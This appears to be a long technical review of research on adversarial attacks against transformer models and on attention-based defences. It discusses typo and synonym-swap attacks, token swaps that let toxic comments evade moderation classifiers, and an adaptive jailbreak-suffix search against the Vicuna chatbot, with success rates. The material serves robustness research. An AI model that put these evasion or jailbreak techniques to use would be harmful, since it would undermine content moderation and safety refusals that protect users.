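Removing an attention head tests its causal role more directly. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) removed heads from BERT and RoBERTa models that classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. They first attacked the models by replacing tokens. In one example, changing "observations" to "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" caused the toxic comment to be classified as non-toxic. They then set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and reran the model on the altered texts.

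On human-written comments from the Jigsaw dataset, removing one attention head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered texts it had misclassified by 70.4 percentage points. For BERT, removing the best head raised accuracy by 50.5 points. Removing heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked almost equally well on the other half.

However, the mix of labels in Jigsaw could account for much of this recovery. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415 comments against RoBERTa, so at least 76% of those were non-toxic comments that the model called toxic after the attack. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would get all of these right and do better than the model without the head.

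There is good evidence that removing the head pushed the model towards "non-toxic". On unaltered comments with equal numbers of each label, removing it cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the head as a selective detector of toxic comments. The head may have contributed to the errors, but the 70.4 points don't measure how much of the attack's effect passed through it.

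The recovery was smaller on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements with a more even mix of labels, where removing RoBERTa's most vulnerable head restored 23.5 points. That head appeared to favour "non-toxic", so removing it may have shifted the model's answers towards "toxic".

### The content path and the weight path

Setting a head's output to zero removes the effect of both its attention weights and its value vectors, so the toxicity experiments can't separate the attention path from the content path. Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran altered texts with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original texts, which would have isolated the content path.

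HackAttend shows that changing the attention weights can reverse an answer even when the words stay the same, but only when someone sets the weights directly. When real words are swapped in sentiment analysis, a reversed answer seems more likely to come through the content path. The weights displayed for the "jammed" example suggest that the weight path could have contributed little, and most attempts at masking failed to change BERT's predictions on film reviews. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't extend to reading comprehension, where changing a few attention entries often changed BERT's answer.

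## How misspellings disrupt attention and content in large language models

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the BERT experiments to separating the content path from the weight path. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured how typos in questions affect larger language models, then restored the original attention, the original content or both. They argue that typos do damage partly by diverting attention from the rest of the question, but their results suggest that diverted attention does little harm unless the typo also damages information that the answer depends on.

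### Accuracy with random typos

The main experiment tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with three random seeds. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage. In PIQA, the model chooses between two solutions to an everyday physical task, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

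Zhu and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words. A keyboard error replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, as in "expkains", and a letter swap exchanges two adjacent letters, as in "meltde". For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which leave the words intact. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | No change | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps | Fillers |
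|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.845 | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.804 | 0.729 | 0.586 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.698 | 0.518 | 0.420 | 0.709 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.397 | 0.276 | 0.201 | 0.378 |

Letter swaps lowered the four models' average accuracy by 24 percentage points on GSM8K, 16 on PIQA, 15 on HellaSwag and 7 on BoolQ. Keyboard errors lowered it most on PIQA, by 16 points, and by 13 on GSM8K. Mathematics was therefore the most fragile task only under letter swaps. With errors in 30% of the words, average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.19 for keyboard errors and 0.11 for swaps, while accuracy on PIQA fell to about 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Results typically varied by less than one percentage point between seeds, so chance can't explain the drops.

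Larger models also made more mistakes when text was misspelled. On 100 GSM8K problems, swaps lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 13 points, but keyboard errors lowered it by only one. Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions per dataset, with its built-in reasoning either off or set to high.

| GPT-5.4 | Questions | No change | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
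| Reasoning off | All four datasets | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.858 |
| Reasoning on | All four datasets | 0.905 | 0.758 | 0.818 |
| Reasoning off | GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning on | GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Reasoning increased the average loss from keyboard errors from 9.3 to 14.7 points, but on PIQA it halved the loss from 16 points to 8. With only 100 questions, a difference of 10 points on one dataset could be chance. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on noisy tasks, provides some independent support for the overall result. It reports that reasoning models were less robust than others in most scenarios. They often failed to filter out the noise and invented details that made it seem sensible.

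### From a typo to diverted attention

Zhu and colleagues' proposed explanation starts with the tokenizer, which usually breaks a misspelled word into pieces. For example, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) changed "inspire" to "inspird" in *Adv-BERT*, and BERT's tokenizer split it into "ins", "pi" and "rd".

These fragments have different embeddings from the original word, which changes the content the model reads. Zhu and colleagues report that the fragments also receive a disproportionate amount of attention, which leaves less for the rest of the question. They call this effect Attention Diversion and measure it as the share of attention that goes to altered tokens. With swaps in 10% of the words, the share was 10% in Llama-3.1, 12% in Mistral, 19% in Gemma-2 and 31% in Qwen3.5. With fillers, it stayed below 2.5%. In Llama-3.1, the share peaked in the middle layers and again near the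 end.

These shares overstate the diversion, because the original words also received some attention. In a check the researchers ran for a later experiment, the fragments received 12.1% of the attention, compared with 7.9% for the original words in the run without typos. The typos therefore drew about 4 extra percentage points.

Individual cases can be much more extreme. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors increased its length from 48 to 63 tokens, and the fragments of the misspelled words received 67% of the attention in four of Llama-3.1's middle layers. The model answered 4 instead of 14.

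### Separating fragmentation from length

Typos add tokens, and added tokens can dilute attention even when they are spelled correctly. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 on 500 GSM8K problems with either typos or a similar number of extra tokens, to rule out length as the cause. Fragmentation here means the number of new tokens a change introduces, divided by the length of the original prompt.

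| Change | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 0.686 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 0.662 |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 0.080 | 0.642 |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 0.682 |

The filler results confirm that a few extra tokens do little harm. The evidence that fragmentation does harm is weaker. Accuracy with keyboard errors was only 2 points lower than with padding, a gap that could be due to chance with 500 problems. Letter swaps fragmented the text just as much as keyboard errors, yet accuracy was higher than with padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't fit their account.

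There is also a larger discrepancy between this control and the main experiment. The model lost 5 points to keyboard errors and 1 to swaps in the control, but 18 and 28 in the main experiment, with the same dataset and stated error rate. The typos in the two experiments can't have been equally damaging, so the control is weak evidence about what caused the large losses.

The study relies instead on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after adjusting for the change in length. But these cases combine typo rates from 5% to 30%, and the regression doesn't adjust for the rate. More typos cause both more fragmentation and more lost information, so fragmentation may partly reflect the number of damaged words.

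In another test, which used Llama-3.3-70B and 100 GSM8K problems, the amount of fragmentation poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Character confusions typical of text-scanning software, at a rate of 20%, produced a fragmentation of 0.154 but lowered accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.93. Swaps at 10% produced a fragmentation of only 0.048 but lowered accuracy to 0.79. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce familiar fragments and swaps produce unfamiliar ones.

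A cleaner way to test fragmentation is to keep the spelling and change only how the text is split. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* by randomly dividing correctly spelled words into smaller tokens from the model's vocabulary. The unfamiliar splits lowered GSM8K scores by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 11.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.1 for OLMo-2-7B. Splitting the text into single characters reduced their scores by 8.5, 16.0 and 35.8 points, respectively.

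Fragmentation alone can therefore be harmful, but it doesn't seem to explain all the damage from typos. Llama-3.1's performance fell less when Zheng and colleagues re-split the whole text than when Zhu and colleagues misspelled a tenth of the words, although the two studies used different prompts. Finer splits can even help. Splitting the text into characters raised Llama-3.1's accuracy at counting letters in a word from 66.5% to 73.5%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), which also compares different splits of identical text, reports that the effect depends on the language.

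### Attention that puts words back together

Fragments may attract attention because the model needs to combine them into a word. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found direct evidence that models combine fragments this way. They split questions into single characters and compared the vectors inside three models with the embeddings of the original tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, up to 97% of the original tokens were among the five closest matches at some position in the text. Splitting the text lowered its score on a set of easy science questions by only 3.5 points.

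Yang and colleagues then blocked attention between characters of the same word. Accuracy fell sharply when they blocked it from the early layers onward, but much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced how many of the original words could be recovered.

Scrambled words seem to trigger a similar process. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. In three Llama models, the last fragment of a word attended more to the word's own fragments as the scrambling increased. Some of this rise is automatic, because the unscrambled words were single tokens. With light scrambling, the last fragment's vector became almost identical to the original word's by the final layer. Removing the surrounding sentence made little difference.

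Other heads respond to typos by spreading their attention. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition. They compared definitions containing typos with correctly spelled ones split into the same number of tokens. The heads that reacted most specifically to typos attended more evenly across the whole text. Evenly spread attention can still divert a larger total share to the fragments of a misspelled word, but the result doesn't fit a simple picture in which each fragment strongly attracts attention.

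Switching off these heads reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on definitions with typos from 0.93 to 0.81. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it more, to 0.76, so the typo-sensitive heads weren't especially important for coping with typos. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they mattered slightly more than random heads.

If attention to fragments helps to repair misspelled words, suppressing it should lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 by reducing attention to tokens whose vectors were far from the average. Accuracy fell, by as much as 31 points on GSM8K. However, their rule penalizes any token with an unusual vector, which may include attention sinks, so reduced attention to misspelled words may not account for the whole drop.

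### Restoring attention, content or both

In the most informative experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on 100 GSM8K problems, both with and without letter swaps in 10% of the words. They combined parts of the two runs of each problem as follows.

1. Match each token in the misspelled problem to its counterpart in the original.
2. To restore attention, replace the attention scores in every attention layer with those from the original run, then apply softmax. If one original token corresponds to K fragments, subtract log K from each fragment's score, so that together they get the weight of one token.
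3. To restore content, replace the embeddings of the fragments with those of the matching original tokens.
4. To restore both, make both replacements in the same run.

The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered. A value of 100% would mean full recovery, and a negative value means accuracy fell below its level with typos alone. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

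| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to swaps | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention restored | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to 10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Content restored | 56% (24 to 88) | 25% (−8 to 56) | −27% (−100 to 15) | 21% (−100 to 83) |
| Both restored | 71% (41 to 103) | 54% (17 to 94) | 45% (9 to 79) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

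Restoring only the original attention pattern made all four models worse, and the change was statistically significant in every model except Mistral. Llama-3.1 gave about 14 more wrong answers per 100 problems. This suggests that the misspelled content is enough to cause errors even without diverted attention. If diverted attention had been the main cause, restoring the original pattern should have removed many of the errors.

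Restoring both the original attention and the original content recovered 45% to 71% of the accuracy lost to typos in three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content are coupled, because the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in every model. It did so largely because restoring attention alone reduced accuracy. In Llama-3.1, restoring content alone recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring attention as well raised this to 71%, a gain of about 5 problems per 100. In Qwen3.5, the joint effect exceeded the sum even though accuracy with both restored was lower than with typos alone.

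The procedure itself probably causes some errors. With the original attention and content restored, a model should perform almost as well as it did without typos, but the best recovery was 71%. One reason is that when a word has broken into three fragments, its embedding goes into all three positions, so the model receives the word three times. Forcing attention scores from one text onto another may also reduce performance, which would make restoring attention look less effective than it is. Qwen3.5 complicates the results further because it combines ordinary attention layers with layers of a different design.

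The result also covers only one task and one error rate. On BoolQ, the typos lowered the models' scores by only 4 to 10 points, too little to calculate a reliable recovery percentage.

### Damaged numbers and irrelevant sentences

Where a typo falls matters more than how much attention it receives. Zhu and colleagues analysed 237 cases in which a model had solved the original GSM8K problem and then received it with letter swaps. The model got the altered problem wrong in 77% of cases where a swap hit a number and 33% of cases where none did. After accounting for this difference, neither the share of attention on altered tokens nor the fraction of tokens altered significantly predicted errors.

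Changing a number can change the problem. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues note that short numbers stay whole after such a swap. A changed number, the strongest predictor of failure on GSM8K, can therefore do damage without fragmentation, the first step of their proposed mechanism. The 33% error rate in the other cases shows that misspelled words can do harm too.

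A second test used GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant sentence added to each problem. Across 400 cases from four models, letter swaps in the relevant text cut accuracy by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0). Swaps in an equally long stretch of irrelevant text cut it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2). Both sets of typos attracted extra attention, so diverting attention had little effect on its own. Zhu and colleagues argue that diversion is harmful when it takes attention from information that appears nowhere else. But the relevant text also contains the numbers needed for the answer, and damaging these would cause errors even if attention didn't shift.

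Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages with typos modelled on human typing. They left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words. When 10% of the words had typos, the largest instruction-tuned model in each of three families lost only 4% to 6% of its average score.

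Accuracy in mathematics still fell, but less severely. Gemma-3-4B solved 53.8% of problems at a 10% typo rate and 38.8% at a 70% rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate of keyboard errors from 10% to 30%, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 73% to 35%. The models, languages and typos differ, but the contrast is what we would expect if damaged numbers caused much of the loss.

Realistic typos were also less harmful than arbitrary ones. When Zhao and colleagues generated typos without regard to keyboard layout, Gemma-3-4B solved only 12.0% of the mathematics problems at the 70% rate. They suggest that models have seen common human typos in training, which would fit the idea that unfamiliar fragments do the most damage.

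Experiments with letter case provide separate evidence that extra attention isn't harmful in itself. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed the case of the words containing the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating uppercase and lowercase letters in those words raised attention to them by up to 2.8 percentage points and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Putting those words in uppercase and the rest of the text in lowercase raised attention by 2.1 points and accuracy by 1.9. However, the capitals may have raised accuracy simply by showing the model which answer was correct.

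Changing letter case usually shifted the accuracy of two reasoning models by less than half a point. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on lost more accuracy to typos. A typo can remove information that reasoning cannot recover, while a change of case keeps every letter in place.

### Attempts to repair the prompt

If misspelled content is the main problem, correcting the spelling should help. Zhu and colleagues tried several methods on Llama-3.1, using 100 questions per dataset. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered.

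| Method | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | 30% | −10% | 13% | −29% |
| Warning the model about typos | −150% | −80% | −25% | −50% |
| Letting the model rewrite the prompt | −600% | −620% | 50% | 0% |
| Letting Llama-3.3-70B rewrite it | 114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages exaggerate changes when the original loss is small. On BoolQ, typos had cut accuracy by only 10 points in the first three rows, so the spell-checker's 30% means three more correct answers. But the drop was large when Llama-3.1 rewrote the BoolQ prompts, from 0.73 to 0.13. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Random yes/no answers would score about 0.50, so many of the responses were probably not usable answers.

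A more elaborate defence looked for rare, surprising or fragmented words and replaced them with similar words from a dictionary. It detected typos fairly well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.77 to 0.81, but restored the original word in only 67% to 70% of cases. It did not significantly improve results for any of the eight combinations of four models and two datasets, and it made results significantly worse for one. A wrong but fluent replacement can do more harm than a typo, because nothing marks it as an error. A dictionary also can't restore a changed number, since 84 is as valid as 48.

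Zhu and colleagues also ran an oracle repair, which replaced the fragments with the exact tokens of the original words. All four models necessarily returned to their original accuracy, because the repaired input was identical to the original prompt. The result sets an upper limit for any repair method, but it doesn't show whether the typos lowered accuracy through attention or through content.

### Random typos and chosen typos

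The main experiment put all its typos in random words, so the losses measure average sensitivity. An attacker would choose which word to misspell. Sun and colleagues compared random and deliberate word choices on BERT, which classified 92.9% of short film reviews correctly. They picked one word in each review and tried misspellings based on keyboard layout and common spelling mistakes.

Misspelling a random word reduced accuracy to 86.1%. Misspelling the word with the largest gradient reduced it to 69.0%, while misspelling the one with the smallest reduced it only to 91.7%. Human readers were slightly less likely to notice typos in the large-gradient words. Given three seconds per sentence, they spotted an average of 15.9 out of 100, compared with 20.0 for random words.

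With ten typos per review, random placement cut accuracy to 39.3%, while the gradient method stalled at 53.0% because it kept returning to words it had already misspelled. The gradient method therefore didn't find the worst case, and a better search would lower accuracy at least as much as either method.

Zhu and colleagues did not run such a search on the larger models, but their results suggest that on mathematics problems it would quickly settle on editing the numbers. Changing a number often changes the correct answer, so many of the most damaging edits would not count as adversarial examples.

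## Whether changing the attention mechanism makes models more robust

If attention makes transformers easy to fool, changing it should make them more robust. A fair test would change only attention, keep accuracy on unaltered inputs the same, and search for new adversarial examples against the changed model. Researchers have tried scoring tokens differently, penalizing sensitive attention, adding randomness during training, and replacing the weighted average. Several of these designs raise accuracy under attack, but few of the experiments meet all three conditions, and some of the largest gains are reported alongside figures that are hard to explain.

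### Scoring tokens by distance

After proving that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, Kim and colleagues designed a version that has one. Their L2 attention scores a pair of tokens by the distance between query and key:

score of token j for token i = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d

Softmax then turns the scores into weights as usual. The query and key matrices must be identical, because otherwise the constant can still be infinite. Each head also multiplies its output by an extra matrix built from the query matrix.

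L2 attention scores each query and key by their negative squared distance, −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖², which expands to 2qᵢ·kⱼ − ‖qᵢ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖². The term ‖qᵢ‖² is the same for the whole row, so it cancels in softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with the dot product doubled and a penalty on keys with large norms. Since the query and key matrices are identical, every token is at distance zero from itself and gives itself the highest score.

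When R is large, L2 attention is much less steep than dot-product attention on the earlier example of three tokens, x, R and −R. With all matrices equal to 1 and x at 0, the derivative of the first output under dot-product attention is 1 at R = 1 and 67 at R = 10. Under L2 attention it is 1.4 at R = 1 and almost exactly 1 at R = 10, because the distant tokens get hardly any weight. Kim and colleagues' bound for these three tokens is 4.9, however large R becomes. For longer texts, the bound grows roughly as √n log n, where n is the number of tokens.

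This guarantee did not make image classifiers more robust. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, compared L2 attention with ordinary attention in three vision transformers on three image datasets. They used two attacks: FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD, which takes several. Both could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. L2 attention was less accurate under attack in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.1% to 79.7% and accuracy under PGD from 22.4% to 13.4%. Training also took 2.5 times as long.

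This result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits only the worst case for one layer. It is also about changes to pixels, so word swaps might give a different result.

### Penalizing sensitive attention

JaSMin, the penalty that Yudin and colleagues derived from their g₁ bound, leaves the attention formula alone and changes the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ maxᵢ log g₁(row i)

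The sum runs over all heads and layers, and the maximum picks the most sensitive row of attention weights in each head. Low values of g₁ rule out moderately concentrated attention. If g₁ stays below 0.16, for example, a row's top weight is either below 0.2 or above 0.8. A second version of the penalty compares g₁ with the same expression for the k-th largest weight, and so favours spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens.

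All the attack results for JaSMin are on images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, one setting of the second version kept clean accuracy at 90.9% and raised accuracy under a four-step PGD attack from 12.9% to 15.4%. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack to 19.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The rival method SpecFormer, which instead limits the size of the query, key and value matrices, left accuracy under attack between 12.6% and 13.1%.

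Most of the gain disappeared under a stronger attack. When pixels could change by at most 2/255, the model with the stronger penalty kept 33.5% accuracy under PGD, a short gradient search, compared with 26.9% for the ordinary model. Under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, the figures were 3.7% and 2.1%. The penalty made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, but it removed few of them.

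The ART method of Bouri and colleagues penalizes the sensitivity of the whole attention output. For each number in a layer's output and each number in its input, they compute an upper bound A on the size of the derivative. They then train with

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × ΣA

The sum covers every pair of numbers in every attention layer and includes both the content path and the weight path. The table shows BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews under three attacks, including BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that adds damaging changes to the embeddings. Text-CRS is a randomized smoothing method, so it does not change attention.

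| Defence | Unaltered reviews | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% | – | – |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, ART raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 5.8% to 64.5%, while the best competing method reached 27.6%. Training with ART on IMDB took 4.52 minutes per epoch, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 49.53 for FreeLB++.

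If these figures hold up, they are the strongest evidence that reducing attention's sensitivity protects text classifiers, but they call for caution. When Bouri and colleagues varied λ, clean accuracy on IMDB was above 99.6% at eight of the nine settings. The other methods in their comparison reached at most 93.5%, and a penalty on attention is unlikely to remove nearly all the remaining errors. One vision transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also much higher with the penalty, at 85.7%, than without it, at 64.7%, so the two models probably differed in more than the penalty.

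The penalty can also fall without any change in the model's behaviour. Each A is proportional to the value matrix, and an output matrix then multiplies the heads' outputs. Halving the value matrix and doubling the output matrix halves the penalty but leaves every prediction the same. In one layer of an image model, ART cut the sum of the bounds from 833 to 0.04. Some of that drop may come from such rescaling, so it doesn't measure how much less sensitive the network became.

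Bouri and colleagues explain ART's large gain against TextFooler by saying that the attack follows local gradients, but TextFooler uses only the model's labels and confidence scores. ART's results don't include a test for miscalibrated confidence, which would be useful because Raina and colleagues found that an overconfident classifier can triple its accuracy under TextFooler without becoming more robust.

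### Random masks and random weights

Training with random disturbances might teach a model not to depend on any single attention weight. S-Attend, which Liong and colleagues proposed alongside their HackAttend experiments, masks each attention entry with a fixed probability of 10%, 20% or 50% while BERT trains. It takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for damaging changes.

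On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, S-Attend with 50% masking scored 52.8% on unaltered texts and 51.4% on texts altered by TextFooler. Ordinary BERT scored 51.8% and 0.8%. FreeLB, an earlier form of FreeLB++, scored 50.4% and 50.2%. On DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, the best S-Attend model scored 54.6% on the altered texts, slightly below FreeLB's 56.2%.

A drop of only 1.4 points under TextFooler is suspiciously small. Liong and colleagues describe the altered texts as augmented test sets, which suggests they generated the texts once and reused them for each defence. In that case, ordinary BERT scored close to zero because the attack selected texts that fooled it. A second BERT, trained the same way from a different random start, might also answer many of them correctly, but the comparison doesn't include one.

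HackAttend is a more demanding test because it searches for damaging masks in each trained model. It showed that BERT's attention was still easy to disrupt after S-Attend training, which applies random masking throughout. With 1% of entries masked, HackAttend still succeeded on 100% of ReClor questions and 97.5% of DREAM questions. With 0.1% masked, S-Attend lowered HackAttend's success rate from 99.6% to 87.1% on ReClor and from 91.2% to 85.1% on DREAM.

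An earlier method makes the weights themselves random. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, replace the exponential of each score with a random number S and then normalize as softmax does:

weight of token j = Sⱼ / (S₁ + … + Sₙ)

Each S comes from a Weibull distribution, which is skewed and covers only positive numbers. The ordinary query-key scores help set the distribution's shape and scale, and training adjusts how much S varies.

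ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was fine-tuned and tested against three standard attacks on five language tasks. With the changed attention mechanism, the share of BAE attacks that failed rose from 29.6% to 32.4% on average. It rose from 13.9% to 25.7% on film reviews but fell from 48.8% to 42.8% on a question-matching task. Clean accuracy improved slightly on all five tasks. In a separate translation model, the change increased the time per training step from 0.08 to 0.11 seconds.

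Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the random connections. But for their accuracy tests, they replaced the random numbers with their averages, which makes the model deterministic. If they did the same under attack, the gain must have come from training with noise, not from randomness hindering the attack.

### Averaging that discounts outliers

An attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, and averages are sensitive to outliers. Hou, Gao and colleagues, in *ProTransformer* (2024), replace this average with a robust one, without retraining the model. They start from the fact that the ordinary output is the vector z that minimizes

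Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖²

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ its value vector. Squaring gives distant vectors a large influence on z. The robust version uses a penalty that grows more slowly and stops growing beyond a distance γ. The method approximates the new minimum by repeating two steps:

1. Give each token a factor wⱼ = max(1/‖vⱼ − z‖ − 1/γ, 0), so that any token farther than γ from the current output gets a factor of zero.
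2. Replace z with the average of the value vectors, using aⱼwⱼ as the new weights after rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose five tokens have the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, each with a weight of 20%. The ordinary average is 4. With γ = 4, the value 12 gets a factor of zero because it is 8 away from the average, while the others get 0.08, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The new average is 2.50. Two more rounds give 2.24 and then 2.05, which is close to 2, the average of the four similar values.

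The result is different if the outlier has most of the attention. Suppose the token with value 12 has 70% of the weight and the other four share the rest equally. The ordinary average is then 9, and 12 is the only value within 4 of it. The robust method removes the other four tokens, which moves the output from 9 to 12. The method protects against unusual content with a modest weight, but it can amplify the damage when an edit gives that content most of the weight.

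The method has no information about which tokens an attacker changed, so it could also discard a token that is unusual for a good reason, such as the only negation in a review. Hou and colleagues found that attacked words lay farther from the attention output than the original words. But their measure of distance rose by less than 20% in each of BERT's first eight layers, so many of the attacked words would hardly stand out as outliers.

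The table shows accuracy on AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic. PWWS is another synonym attack. "Adversarial training" means training on examples from the attack used in the test.

| Model | Unaltered | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| BERT with FreeLB | 94.2% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
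| BERT with adversarial training | 94.1% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 42.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT with robust averaging | 93.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Both adversarial training and robust averaging | 94.0% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Robust averaging did about as well as FreeLB without any training, but its clean accuracy was one point lower. Combining it with adversarial training worked better than either alone. Three rounds of reweighting per layer increased BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

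Robust averaging helps less when the attack has to preserve meaning more strictly. With TextFooler's default minimum of 0.5 for the similarity between a word and its replacement, robust averaging raised ALBERT's accuracy under attack from 20.6% to 48.9%. With a minimum of 0.9, it raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 82.7%. When the whole altered sentence had to be at least 0.95 similar to the original, accuracy was 90.5% without robust averaging and 90.4% with it. Much of the benefit therefore comes from resisting loose substitutions, which often change a text's meaning.

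The image results don't compare models at equal clean accuracy. Hou and colleagues' main comparison lists a vision transformer with 98.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 33.4% under a PGD attack at 8/255. Their breakdown by setting shows that these figures come from different versions of the model. The version with 33.4% accuracy under attack had a clean accuracy of 91.4%, while the one with 98.4% clean accuracy had 3.0% under the same attack.

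Larger language models also needed a different penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the original penalty, which ignores distant tokens, reduced accuracy on unaltered text too much. A Huber penalty preserved more of that accuracy. It leaves tokens within a distance δ at full weight and gradually discounts those beyond it. The original penalty worked adequately in T5, which has 770 million parameters. When an attack altered 12 words of T5's instructions, robust averaging raised accuracy from 29.7% to 61.4%. With three altered words, accuracy was 71.3% with robust averaging and 73.3% without it.

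### Attacks designed for the defended model

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, as the attack that broke defensive distillation did. Running a new TextFooler attack on a defended model is partly adaptive, since the attack uses that model's confidence scores. But it keeps the same word ranking, candidate list and stopping rule. The tests of ART, stochastic attention and robust averaging on text classifiers all used standard attacks of this kind.

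Hou and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The attack searches for a jailbreak suffix, a string of odd tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They first tested the defended model with suffixes found on the ordinary Vicuna, then searched for new ones on the defended model itself. The table gives the attack success rates, with the longest search they report in the last column.

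| Model | Suffixes found on ordinary Vicuna | Suffixes found on the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Vicuna | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Robust averaging, δ = 0.3 | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Robust averaging, δ = 0.5 | 36.4% | 82.4% |

With δ = 0.3, the defence reduced the success of existing suffixes by 70 percentage points but the success of new ones by only 9. Most of the apparent protection came from testing suffixes that an attacker had tailored to another model. The strongest setting, δ = 0.1, cut the success of existing suffixes to 1.8%, but the adaptive results don't include it. Hou and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.4 points under adaptive attack, using the best value of δ for each length of search. A defender couldn't choose those values in advance.

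An attacker has far more freedom in choosing a jailbreak suffix than in choosing synonyms. A synonym attack adapted to robust averaging might still be possible. Based on the worked example, it would probably search for replacements whose value vectors stay within γ of the output, or that receive most of the attention. TextFooler may happen to pick such words, but it doesn't search for them.

### What an improvement reveals about the cause

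Even if a change to attention improved robustness against every attack, that would not prove that attention caused the weakness, because the change could be filtering out errors that arise earlier in the model. For example, a model's embedding table might place "films" far from "film", so that replacing one with the other produces an unusual value vector. Robust averaging may discard that vector and restore the prediction, even though the embeddings caused the error.

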